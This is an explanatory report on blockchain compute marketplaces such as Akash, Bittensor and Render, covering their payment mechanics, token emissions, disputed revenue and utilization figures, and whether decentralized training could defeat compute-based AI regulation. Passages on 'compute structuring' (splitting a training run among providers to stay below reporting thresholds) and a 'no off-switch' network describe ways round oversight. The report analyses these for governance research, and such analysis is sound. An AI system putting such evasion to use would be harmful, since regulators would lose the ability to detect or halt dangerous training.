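# Blockchain compute marketplaces: what they have delivered and whether they make AI training ungovernable

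## What compute marketplaces are, and why they matter for the oversight of AI

A compute marketplace is a network where owners of computer processors rent them to strangers, with a blockchain to settle the payment. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so no bank or company has to run it. Customers usually pay in tokens, which are units of digital money that people trade for ordinary currency. Most of these networks issue their own tokens. Golem, Akash, io.net, Render and Bittensor are the best-known examples of compute marketplaces. Those who offer hardware are called providers, and they may own anything from one gaming computer to a hall full of servers.

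The idea of pooling strangers' machines is older than the blockchain. Gensyn's *Why the future of training is decentralized* draws on volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of alien life, and Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. Marketplaces pay people for the kind of idle hardware that these volunteers lent for free.

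Buyers come to these marketplaces because the AI boom made the best graphics processing units (GPUs) scarce and expensive. AI developers depend on these chips, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Many of the people who build marketplaces also distrust the large clouds, the rental data centers of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, that one company's control over data, hardware and training creates a single point of failure and puts private data at risk. Some of them work at FLock.io, a company in the same business, so their objections are better evidence of what motivates the builders than of what is wrong with clouds.

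The blockchain is used mostly for bookkeeping. It can release a payment automatically once a programmed condition is met, and it keeps a public record of who received what. The computing happens on the provider's machine, and a ledger entry does not prove that the provider did the work correctly. Lui and colleagues, who favor the technology, warn that decentralization does not by itself make a system secure.

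### Three kinds of network

Golem, Akash and io.net are marketplaces where customers rent all or part of a machine and run whatever software they like on it. On some of these markets, providers bid against each other for the job. Golem raised its initial funding through a token sale in November 2016, Akash launched its blockchain in September 2020, and io.net issued its token in June 2024.

Render began as a network only for turning three-dimensional scenes into finished images for film and design. The graphics-software company OTOY first sold Render's token in October 2017 and opened the network to the public in April 2020.

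Bittensor, which went live in January 2021, rewards contributions instead of renting out machines. Its providers, called miners, compete at set tasks, one of which is training AI models. Other participants score the results, and the network creates new tokens and shares them out according to the scores. Miners receive these tokens whether or not any customer has paid.

Lui and colleagues group the networks by stage of AI development, placing Akash, io.net and Render together as suppliers of computing and Bittensor under training. For oversight, the source of funding matters more. A rental market grows only as far as customers will pay for machines, while a network funded by token emissions can pay for a training run that nobody has ordered, as long as people buy its token.

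### How to measure a training run

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model a large body of data and, step by step, adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the size of a run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Some policy documents confuse the two.

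The size of a run follows from four quantities:

FLOP of the run = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives an example of how much computation a given number of chips can perform. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, a coarse but fast format. At 40 percent of top speed, 200,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, roughly the commenter's guess for the training compute of the largest models of early 2026. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 16,000 H100s for three months, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,600. The chip runs at half the speed with the finer 16-bit format, so each run needs twice as many chips.

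Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by adding up the speed of all the chips and dividing by the speed of one H100. Amazon's Trainium 2 chip reaches about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the same 8-bit format, so 300,000 of them make some 195,000 H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out a chip's memory and the speed of its links to other chips, so gaming cards with the same total may be unable to do the same job. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, the first pool of computers to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but caution that the figure shows only a rough order of magnitude because protein simulation and AI training load a machine so differently.

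### Why governments count chips

Compute-based oversight means rules that use chips, data centers or the amount of training computation to find and regulate AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the reasoning behind these rules. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of equipment that draw a great deal of power. They are excludable because a government can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licenses. Computation is also quantifiable, which gives a regulator a rough proxy for a model's abilities before anyone has tested it. Data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree because anyone can copy them. Supporters usually add that very few companies make the chips.

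In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest AI training runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cited projections that it would reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

Several laws apply this reasoning by setting numerical thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size, and cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that most state bills still use the order's threshold as their reference point.

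| Law | Training computation | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ FLOP for models with presumed "systemic risk" | The European AI Office can designate smaller models | Duties apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Main duties only for developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
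| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same revenue test | Signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Threshold modeled on California and New York | Revenue test; outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |

A Massachusetts bill uses the same two tests as California's law, while a Michigan bill counts dollars spent on computing instead of FLOP. The duties are modest. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

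Critics want to raise the compute threshold in Europe and lower it in the United States. They say Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from 2023, covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Critics of the US threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, say it covers too few models. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above it in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

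In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), which reported the disclosure, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. If a company can advance the frontier with less compute than the legal threshold, the number of chips is a weaker guide to danger than lawmakers assumed, with or without marketplaces.

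A second weakness, according to Ansari, is that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Two developments could spread AI training beyond single large, visible sites, and policy debate often conflates them. In distributed training, one organization trains a model across several sites that it controls, usually because enough electricity is easier to find in several places than in one. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute machines to one training run over the internet. Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on GPUs on several continents. It has about 10 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models.

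Training across one company's data centers and training on machines pooled from many owners share techniques and vocabulary. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which only a giant company could attempt. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also applies the word to the several data centers of one firm. It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, as saying that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a frontier model, even across multiple locations, so governments have a short list to watch. That is a good answer to worries about distributed training, but it does not settle what happens if thousands of small owners pool their machines, because none of them would be on the list.

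The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for training without any central coordinator, but note that no training protocol has fully reached that state. Prime Intellect, for example, organized INTELLECT-1. Ownership of the machines is the more practical test, because it distinguishes between existing runs. By that test, a customer who leased GPUs from a hundred providers on Akash and used them together in one training run would be doing decentralized training, even though one person controlled it.

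A single organization can also hide a large training run by dividing it among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats such splitting as one of the main ways to train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. The method doesn't require a blockchain, though a marketplace that asks customers for little information might make it easier.

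### The claim that training could become ungovernable

The strong claim about compute marketplaces is that they would let anyone build the most powerful AI systems, whatever governments wanted. On this view, governments can regulate frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, because a few companies do it in a few enormous buildings. If thousands of chip owners could instead train such a model together over the internet, with tokens to pay them and software to coordinate them, there would be no building to inspect or company to fine. Export controls would come too late for chips already in private hands.

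Some people look forward to this. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) argues that the usual account of a race between the United States and China leaves out a third competitor. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* says there is "no core technical blocker" to training by volunteers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says that compute governance depends on chips being a bottleneck, and that decentralized training directly attacks that bottleneck if developers can split the work into pieces small enough for consumer hardware. Most supporters talk about wider access and a counterweight to the largest firms rather than about escaping the law. Many also have money at stake. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the field's leading startups had raised about $145 million.

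The same prospect alarms people who think governments may need to halt a dangerous system. Kryś and colleagues, who take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad overall, describe a "no off-switch" problem. A peer-to-peer network could keep training or running a model even if individual machines dropped out, with no obvious party to hold responsible. They still expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead and export controls to remain useful, because decentralized methods change how developers connect chips without reducing the number they need.

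Experts' main doubt about decentralized frontier training has shifted from technical feasibility to economics. In March 2025 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* has since concluded that decentralized training is technically feasible at frontier scale, and reports that the size of such runs is growing about twentyfold a year. The paper still considers it unlikely that decentralized developers will gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade.

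Ungovernable training would need five conditions to hold at the same time:

1. **Enough suitable chips.** Providers would have to offer tens of thousands of H100-equivalents or more, with enough memory for a large model, and keep them available for months.
2. **A way to join them in one run.** By Pluralis's account, internet connections carry data roughly 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than the links inside a data center.
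3. **Work that others can check.** A stranger who earns tokens for computation can profit by faking it, and a saboteur can spoil the model for everyone.
4. **Someone who pays.** Chips and electricity cost the same whoever owns them, so customers, investors or buyers of newly issued tokens must cover the bill.
5. **Nobody who can see or stop it.** If the run depends on one coordinating company, or on a few large providers, a government has someone to call.

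*The Closing Window* observes that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. A network could therefore cause trouble without catching up with the leading companies if smaller training runs became dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure led the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) to worry within a day, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to matter. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had described only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Even if the worry is right, marketplaces would be only part of the problem. On the assumptions above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,600 H100s running for three months, and a company with that many in its own building could do the training without a marketplace.

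## How a job is bought, run and paid for

Akash's documentation describes each step of a rental, from the customer's order to the provider's payment.

### From order to lease on Akash

The customer writes a specification, a short text file that lists the programs to run, the processors and memory they need, and the highest price the customer will pay. Each program comes in a container, a package that includes everything the program needs to run on another machine. The customer then posts the request to Akash's blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5.

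An order for the hardware then opens for about five minutes while providers bid in a reverse auction, where sellers compete to offer one buyer a low price. Providers' software watches for orders and bids automatically, so most bids arrive within two minutes. The customer can choose any bid. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* advises customers to weigh a provider's record and location as well as price, and to distrust unusually low prices.

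Accepting a bid creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine. The customer sends the provider instructions, called a manifest, over an ordinary encrypted internet connection. The provider downloads the containers and starts them, usually within a minute. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the customer can later update the software but must close the lease and order again to add GPUs or switch providers.

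The deposit sits in escrow, an account on the blockchain that pays the provider automatically. Payment goes out with every block, the batch of entries that the blockchain adds about every six seconds:

cost per hour = bid per block × 600 blocks

At a bid of $0.0085 per block, the machine costs $5.10 an hour and a $5 deposit lasts just under an hour. If the deposit runs out, the containers stop at once. If the customer closes the lease early, they get the unspent part of the deposit back.

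These small payments limit how much either side can lose, but customers pay for time rather than results, so a customer with a slow or faulty machine has to notice the problem and end the lease. Providers can end a lease too, so a training run of several months would need every provider to stay. Akash Network says providers rarely leave, but they have little to lose by doing so, because they lock up tokens only while a bid or lease is active.

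Until March 2026, Akash took a percentage of rental payments and gave it to people who staked its token, AKT. It no longer charges that fee, but companies that serve the market still charge for their services. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) would give Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, 10 percent of the revenue from ordinary leases on GPUs that the network's community fund paid for. Half of that 10 percent would cover card processing and the conversion of dollars into AKT. For capacity reserved in advance, the company would get 30 percent, with a third of that share for finding the customers.

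### How Golem and Render differ

Golem suits jobs whose pieces can run independently. The customer's software splits the job into pieces, such as the frames of an animation, sends them to several providers and assembles the results. AI training is harder to divide this way because the machines must keep exchanging updates to the model.

Render sells finished images instead of time on a machine. It sets prices with OctaneBench, a test of how fast a GPU renders scenes in OTOY's software. A card with twice the score does about twice the work in an hour and earns its owner about twice as much, so a job costs the customer about the same on either card. The score is a poor guide to how well a card would train an AI model.

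Render also burns the tokens that customers spend, permanently removing them from circulation, and pays providers with newly created ones. Akash adopted a version of this method in 2026.

### Stable prices and an unstable token

Akash originally priced leases in its token, AKT. If the token's price rose during a lease, the customer paid more dollars for the same machine, and if it fell, the provider earned less. Javed (2026) says in *Q1 2026 Report*, a summary on Akash's own blog, that companies would not start a month-long training job if its cost could swing by 20 percent.

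Akash's first remedy was to accept USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Customers liked the steady prices and spent more, but they no longer needed AKT, so demand for it weakened. That was less a problem for customers than for AKT's holders, who vote on changes to the network.

The system they approved, which went live on March 23, 2026, puts AKT back into every payment:

1. The customer hands over AKT, or pays by card and Akash's website buys the AKT. The system takes these tokens out of circulation and issues credits called ACT, each worth one dollar of computing. Nobody can trade ACT.
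2. The escrow account pays the provider in ACT.
3. The provider exchanges the ACT for AKT at that moment's price. Akash Network's *Provider Settlement* describes this as a separate step, so providers can choose when to convert.

The effect on the supply of AKT depends on how its price moves between the first step and the third:

AKT removed = dollars spent ÷ price when the customer buys credits

AKT issued = dollars spent ÷ price when the provider converts them

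Akash Network's design document, *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, gives the example of a $1,000 purchase. With AKT, the network's token, at $1.14, the purchase removes 877 AKT from the supply. If the price has risen to $1.50 when the provider converts the payment to AKT, the system issues 667 AKT, a net decrease of 210. If the price has fallen to $0.90, the system issues 1,111 AKT, a net increase of 234.

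Javed (2026) nevertheless writes in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* that every dollar spent permanently reduces the supply. That is true only when AKT's price rises. Daodu (2026) reported in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that AKT was at $0.61 on November 3, down 12.1 percent in a week. A customer who bought $1,000 of credits at the start of that week would have removed about 1,440 AKT from the supply, and a provider converting those credits at the end would have received about 1,640 AKT.

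Akash keeps the AKT it has removed in a reserve and pays providers from it, creating new tokens only if the reserve falls short. It also tracks the ratio of the reserve's dollar value to the credits outstanding. A ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning. Below 0.90, the system stops issuing new credits, although customers can still add AKT to keep existing jobs running. The ratio for just the credits sold at the start of that November week would have been 0.88 by the end of the week, but tokens left over from earlier purchases could have kept the overall ratio higher.

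Customers and providers get prices in dollars, while AKT's holders carry most of the risk because new tokens dilute their holdings when AKT's price falls.

### How Bittensor pays without a customer

Bittensor's blockchain creates 0.5 TAO, its main token, every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 TAO a day. The rate was twice as high until December 2025, and it will keep halving as the total approaches a cap of 21 million.

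The new TAO goes to subnets, which are separate contests within Bittensor. Each subnet's owner sets a task, such as supplying GPUs or training a model, and the rules for judging the work. Miners do the task, and validators score their work. Each subnet has its own token, called alpha, which people can buy and sell for TAO.

A subnet's share of the new TAO depends mainly on the recent average price of its alpha. From November 2025, Bittensor instead based shares on how much TAO people moved into and out of each subnet, but Bittensor's *Emission* says it returned to prices in June 2026. Under either method, investors decide which subnets grow, and they may be attracted by a subnet's many paying customers or by a promising story.

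The TAO supports the market for alpha, and the subnet's participants receive newly created alpha, usually every 72 minutes. By default, 41 percent goes to miners, 41 percent to validators and their backers, and 18 percent to the subnet's owner. To pay an electricity bill, a miner has to sell the alpha for TAO and then the TAO for dollars.

Validators score the miners, and the scores determine how the miners' share is split among them. A validator's influence depends on its stake, which is the tokens that it and its backers have deposited. To stop one validator from favoring a miner, Bittensor caps each miner's scores at the highest score that validators with about half the stake support.

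Bittensor's *Emissions* gives an example with three validators, who hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake. They give one miner scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Only the first validator supports a score above 0.20, so the 0.60 becomes 0.20. After the same adjustment for two other miners, this miner gets 26 percent of the miners' pay, compared with about 34 percent without the adjustment. The formula rewards agreement among validators, so its reliability depends on how well they check the work.

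Customer demand isn't part of these calculations, so a miner with good scores receives alpha even if nobody has rented its GPU. The money comes from people who buy the tokens miners sell, and from existing holders, whose share of the total supply shrinks as Bittensor creates more tokens.

### One GPU, two sources of income

Manifold, the company behind a Bittensor subnet called Targon, has published a figure that makes a comparison possible. In an undated post, Manifold's *No Such Thing As Free Gas*, it says miners were earning about $2.80 an hour from emissions for supplying an H200, a data-center GPU with more memory than the H100. Suppose the same GPU could also rent for $2.80 an hour on Akash and found a customer for 60 percent of a 30-day month. Before electricity and fees, the provider would earn:

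| | Customer on Akash | Emissions on Bittensor |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 432 | 720 |
| Income for the month | $1,210 | $2,016 |
| Who pays | The customer | Buyers and holders of tokens |
| Income if the network's token is worth 25 percent less | $1,210 | $1,512, unless the subnet pays out more tokens |

The rental price and the 60 percent are assumptions. If customers rented every hour, the two incomes would be equal. At 60 percent, the provider would have to charge $4.67 an hour to earn as much from customers as from emissions. The Akash provider also eventually receives tokens, about 1,980 AKT at the November price, but until the provider converts, the number of tokens changes with their price so that the dollar value stays the same.

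### What emissions do to the supply of hardware

Emissions let a network attract hardware before it has customers. This helps a new marketplace, because customers won't come until it has machines, and providers won't wait months for income. But it also makes the number of GPUs on offer poor evidence of demand.

Lium, a GPU rental market that runs as a Bittensor subnet, gives providers 95 percent of what renters pay, plus "idle pay" from token emissions for the hours when nobody rents their GPUs. According to one version of Lium's documentation, the subnet reserves 13 percent of its provider emissions for rented machines and allows up to 87 percent for unrented ones.

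An illustrative example in Lium's guide for providers suggests that emissions can make up most of a provider's income. A machine with eight H100s, priced at $0.20 an hour, might earn $3,000 to $4,000 a month from rent and emissions together. Even if that price is for each GPU and the machine is never idle, rent would bring in $1,152 a month, so emissions would have to supply more than 60 percent of the income.

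A subsidy like this can attract more machines than a network can use. At a given token price, the miners on a subnet share a fixed sum. In an August 2026 snapshot, Targon's miners were together due about 2,950 alpha a day, worth about 167 TAO. If the number of GPUs had doubled, with the new ones as good as the old, each would have earned half as much.

Both subnets therefore try to limit the subsidy. Lium reduces idle pay when too many GPUs of one model are idle. According to Lium's *Idle pay and rented extra*, providers who charge more than a set price for their GPU model get no idle pay, which discourages them from listing a GPU at a price nobody would accept. Manifold withheld 70 percent of Targon's emissions so that TAO holders would not pay more than the market rate for computing. It planned to release more as GPUs joined, and said it had a duty to earn more than $2.80 an hour from customers.

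By Manifold's arithmetic, it could have more than tripled the 30 percent it paid out, enough to pay the owners of three times as many H200s at the same rate. But the reserve was in tokens, and a fall in their price would have shrunk it. Manifold warns that volatile income does not suit owners who make regular interest payments on their hardware. These owners can move their GPUs to a rental market or an ordinary cloud company when emissions lose value, so a marketplace that gains hardware quickly may also lose it quickly.

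### What the blockchain records

Most of what happens in a compute marketplace happens outside the blockchain:

| | On the blockchain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | Provider registration, orders, bids, leases, escrow payments | Manifests, containers, data, computation, card payments, the customer website |
| Bittensor | Registration, stake, validators' scores, emissions | The miners' work, the data, the validators' tests |

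Anyone can look up how much hardware an Akash account requested, which provider supplied it, at what price and for how long. Outsiders can't learn this much about the customers of an ordinary cloud company. However, the account doesn't have to be linked to a name, and the record doesn't show whether the GPUs were training a model or rendering a film.

The public record may not stay on Akash's own blockchain. Akash's token holders voted in November 2026 to move AKT to Solana, a larger blockchain that many projects share. Daodu notes that moving the marketplace itself requires another vote, which has not been scheduled.

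Many customers never deal with the blockchain directly. According to Javed's *2025 Year in Review*, they can sign in to Akash's website with a GitHub or Google account and pay by credit card, while the site manages the tokens for them. Buying computing this way is much like buying it from any other online company, and the website and card processor have records that the blockchain lacks.

Providers may also depend on a company. Akash Homenode, a service for people who rent out gaming GPUs from home, keeps 30 percent of the revenue. In return, according to its *How Earnings Work*, Overclock Labs runs the software that assigns jobs, the private network that connects the homes, the monitoring and the payouts. Owners must verify their identity before they receive any money. On Lium, providers lose their idle pay if they leave the company's Discord chat server.

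## How much computing is sold, and what it is used for

Published accounts measure the size of a compute marketplace in five ways: listed capacity, capacity online, utilization, customer spending and token emissions. A single network's largest hardware count can be more than a hundred times the number of GPUs its customers are using.

### What each measure leaves out

Listed capacity is the hardware that providers have registered, while capacity online is the part that is connected and ready for work. Own Your Mind, an unsigned review site, reports that io.net has 327,000 registered GPUs but only about 6,720 verified as active each day, after an episode of faked hardware in 2024.

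A GPU listed on a marketplace's website may not be available to rent. In *Akash Network*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they tried to rent a single H200 but could not get one, or an H100. They then requested an AMD data-center chip and several Nvidia gaming cards, and waited hours for bids.

Two machines with the same chips may also do different amounts of work. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to slow links between chips, overheating, faults and competition from other users, as well as owners who overstate what they have. For AMD's MI300X chip, a rating projected from data sheets and one calibrated on measured performance differ by 74 percent. The researchers have an interest in the problem, because they are developing a metering system to solve it.

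Utilization is the share of the offered hours that customers have leased:

utilization = leased GPU-hours ÷ offered GPU-hours

Utilization rises when customers lease more, but also when providers leave. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports an example from Akash, measured by the crypto research firm Messari. In the first quarter of 2026, customers used 21 percent fewer ordinary processors than in the quarter before, but providers withdrew 47 percent of the capacity, so utilization rose from 17.7 to 26.1 percent.

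Customer spending is harder to inflate, but its growth depends on the currency used to measure it. According to Javed, Akash's customers spent 467 percent more AKT in 2025 than in 2024, but AKT was worth much less in 2025, so their spending in dollars rose by only about 113 percent. Spending can also include a network's own money. In September 2025 Akash raised the free credit for new customers from $10 to $100, and such credits may account for some of the spending on its blockchain.

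Emissions are the new tokens a network pays out. Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2026), a survey of networks on the Solana blockchain, reports that they paid hardware owners more than $100 million in 2025 and took in $17 million in revenue. The two totals cover slightly different lists of networks, and both include mobile-phone and mapping networks as well as compute marketplaces.

Akash's new tokens go mainly to people who stake AKT, rather than to providers. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained* puts the growth in AKT's supply at about 9 percent a year. With 292 million AKT in circulation at $0.61 each in June 2026, the new tokens are worth about $16 million a year, five times what Akash's customers spent in 2025.

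### Why Akash's figures conflict

Commentators have credited Akash with $5 million of spending in a single quarter. Messari counted $253,250 of lease revenue in the same quarter, the first of 2026. The larger number is a running total of everything customers have ever spent, as Javed notes in the summary at the top of Akash's quarterly report. The yearly and quarterly figures confirm it:

| Period | Customer spending on Akash |
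|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,384,554 |
| 2025 | $3,154,814 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $253,250 |
| Total | $4,792,618 |

That leaves about $200,000 for the years before 2024, when Akash was much smaller. The body of Akash's report is easier to misread because it describes Akash as having "crossed an all-time high of $5 million" in the first 90 days of 2026. Crouton Digital took this to mean that customers had spent it all "within just 90 days", which is about twenty times too much. Daodu repeated Akash's claim that spending had reached an all-time high in the quarter, but the $5 million is a cumulative total, which reaches a new high whenever anyone spends anything.

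Annualized figures cause a different problem, because a good quarter may not repeat. BlockEden.xyz (2026), the blog of a blockchain services company, reports lease income of $851,700 for the third quarter of 2025 and an annual rate of about $4.2 million. Four quarters at $851,700 would bring in only $3.4 million, and income fell to $460,510 in the next quarter and $253,250 in the one after.

The last of these falls, 45 percent, came while the number of new leases rose 27 percent to 43,540. Both figures can be right, because the average new lease brought in about $6, down from $13. Leases were also short:

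average length of a lease = leases active at one time ÷ new leases per day

Akash had 583 active leases and about 484 new ones a day, so the average lease lasted 1.2 days, down from 1.6 days in the previous quarter. Free trials may explain part of this, since Akash closes a trial customer's deployment after 24 hours. Revenue probably fell mainly because customers leased 57 percent fewer GPUs.

Akash customers placed 3.1 million orders ("deployments") in 2025, 466 percent more than in 2024, but new leases rose only 2 percent, to 126,025. Most orders therefore never led to a lease. Javed attributes the pattern to AI agents renting machines for brief tasks. The short leases are consistent with this explanation, but the same review mentions a spam attack in March 2025, which may have inflated the number of orders.

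Estimates of GPU utilization on Akash range from a quarter to more than 80 percent, partly because they count different hardware. In Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, claimed "near 100% utilization" for the most powerful GPUs but about 50 percent for all GPUs. The abstract of his conference talk, *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*, gives about 70 percent for "resource utilization", a term that could also cover CPUs and memory.

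Estimates of Akash Network's utilization differ mostly because they cover different dates. Javed gives an average of 60 percent for 2025, and an undated snapshot of Akash's dashboard shows a similar 66 percent, with 427 of 645 GPUs on lease. Messari's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is 33.7 percent, about the same as in the previous quarter. Crypto AI Tracker, an unsigned website, reports that utilization fell 46 percent in the last quarter of 2025, which would put the third quarter between 50 and 62 percent. So 60 percent is a plausible average for most of 2025, but utilization was well below that by the end of the year.

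Messari reports that customers leased an average of 84 of Akash's 334 GPUs, which it gives as 33.7 percent, but 84 is 25 percent of 334. The 33.7 percent figure would be correct if Akash had about 250 GPUs. Subtracting the 84 leased GPUs from the reported total gives 250, so that total may count leased GPUs twice.

The claims of more than 80 percent have no such support. BlockEden.xyz applies the figure to the period "heading into 2026", for which Messari found that about a third of the GPUs were leased. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* also gives a rate above 80 percent and mentions "hundreds of independent providers", though Messari counted 58.

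Akash has recovered since the spring. DefiLlama, a website that tracks payments on blockchains, listed $314,304 in fees for Akash in the 30 days to early December 2026. If DefiLlama counts fees the way Messari does, Akash took in more in those 30 days than in the whole first quarter.

### Render, io.net and Aethir

Outsiders can check Render's sales more easily than most because the network burns tokens worth 95 percent of each payment, with the other 5 percent going to OTOY. DefiLlama estimates from the burned tokens that customers paid about $2.65 million in the year to early December 2026. Syndica's *Deep Dive* for April 2026 separately counted $221,000 in burned tokens for the month, which is close to DefiLlama's $231,838 once the 5 percent is added back.

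The business is small and uneven. Customers spent $85,456 in June 2026 and $834,203 in October, and October accounted for almost a third of the year's total. Disruption Banking says Render has up to 5,600 active GPU machines. A year's spending divided among that many machines is about $1.30 per machine per day.

In April 2026 Render's token holders voted to handle payments for Salad, a company that rents out about 60,000 gaming GPUs in people's homes. This increased Render's listed capacity more than tenfold. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Salad expects about $4.3 million in first-year revenue from the arrangement. That is about 20 cents per GPU per day, so either most of the cards will be idle most of the time or Salad will sell most of its computing elsewhere.

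The best figures for io.net come from the company's own website. Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2025) reports revenue of $931,000 for October 2025, and in December customers used about 1.4 million compute hours. If a compute hour means one hour on one GPU, that equals about 1,900 GPUs running continuously, which is 28 percent of the 6,720 that *Own Your Mind* counts as active and less than 1 percent of those registered. Dividing October's revenue by December's hours gives a price of about 67 cents an hour, well below the hourly price of an H100, so the work probably ran largely on cheaper cards. *Own Your Mind* also mentions reported revenue of more than $20 million a year in early 2025, while October's revenue equals about $11 million a year.

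Aethir, which supplies GPUs to gaming and AI companies, claims far more than any of these. BlockEden.xyz (2026) puts Aethir's revenue at $166 million a year, annualized from the third quarter of 2025, and says it has delivered more than 1.5 billion compute hours to AI customers. These claims are hard to reconcile, because even if Aethir had earned $166 million in each of three years, it would have charged only 33 cents an hour, which is very little for the data-center GPUs that large AI customers usually want.

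Aethir's revenue claim is also hard to compare with blockchain records. DailyCoin's *DePIN Hits $10B* reports Messari's estimate that all decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePIN) together had $72 million of revenue on blockchains in 2025. These include compute marketplaces and networks for storage, mobile coverage and mapping. Aethir's claim is more than twice that total. It could still be true if most customers pay by ordinary contract, but then the evidence would have to be in Aethir's accounts rather than on a blockchain.

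### How many GPUs the money would pay for

Dividing revenue by the price of a well-known chip puts the networks on one scale. The H100-hour is a natural unit. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures contracts in computing that use it, according to Li and colleagues. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The conversion is:

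H100s running without pause = revenue ÷ price per hour ÷ hours in the period

The $253,250 for Akash's first quarter would have bought about 108,000 H100 hours at $2.35 an hour, enough to run 50 H100s continuously for the quarter's 2,160 hours. At $2 an hour, it would have paid for 59.

| Network and period | GPUs | Utilization | Revenue | H100s at $2.35 an hour | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
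| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | 250 to 334, mixed types | 25–34% | $253,250 | 50 | Messari, in TokenPost |
| Akash, 30 days to early December 2026 | – | – | $314,304 | 190 | DefiLlama |
| Render, year to early December 2026 | Up to 5,600 machines, before Salad | – | $2.65 million | 130 | DefiLlama; machines from Disruption Banking |
| io.net, October 2025 | About 6,720 active each day, mixed types | About 28% | $931,000 | 530 | io.net, in Syndica; GPUs from Own Your Mind |
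| Aethir, annualized from third quarter of 2025 | – | – | $166 million | 8,100 | Aethir's claim, in BlockEden.xyz |

The table has no row for Golem, for lack of comparable figures, or for Bittensor, whose blockchain records emissions but not what customers pay.

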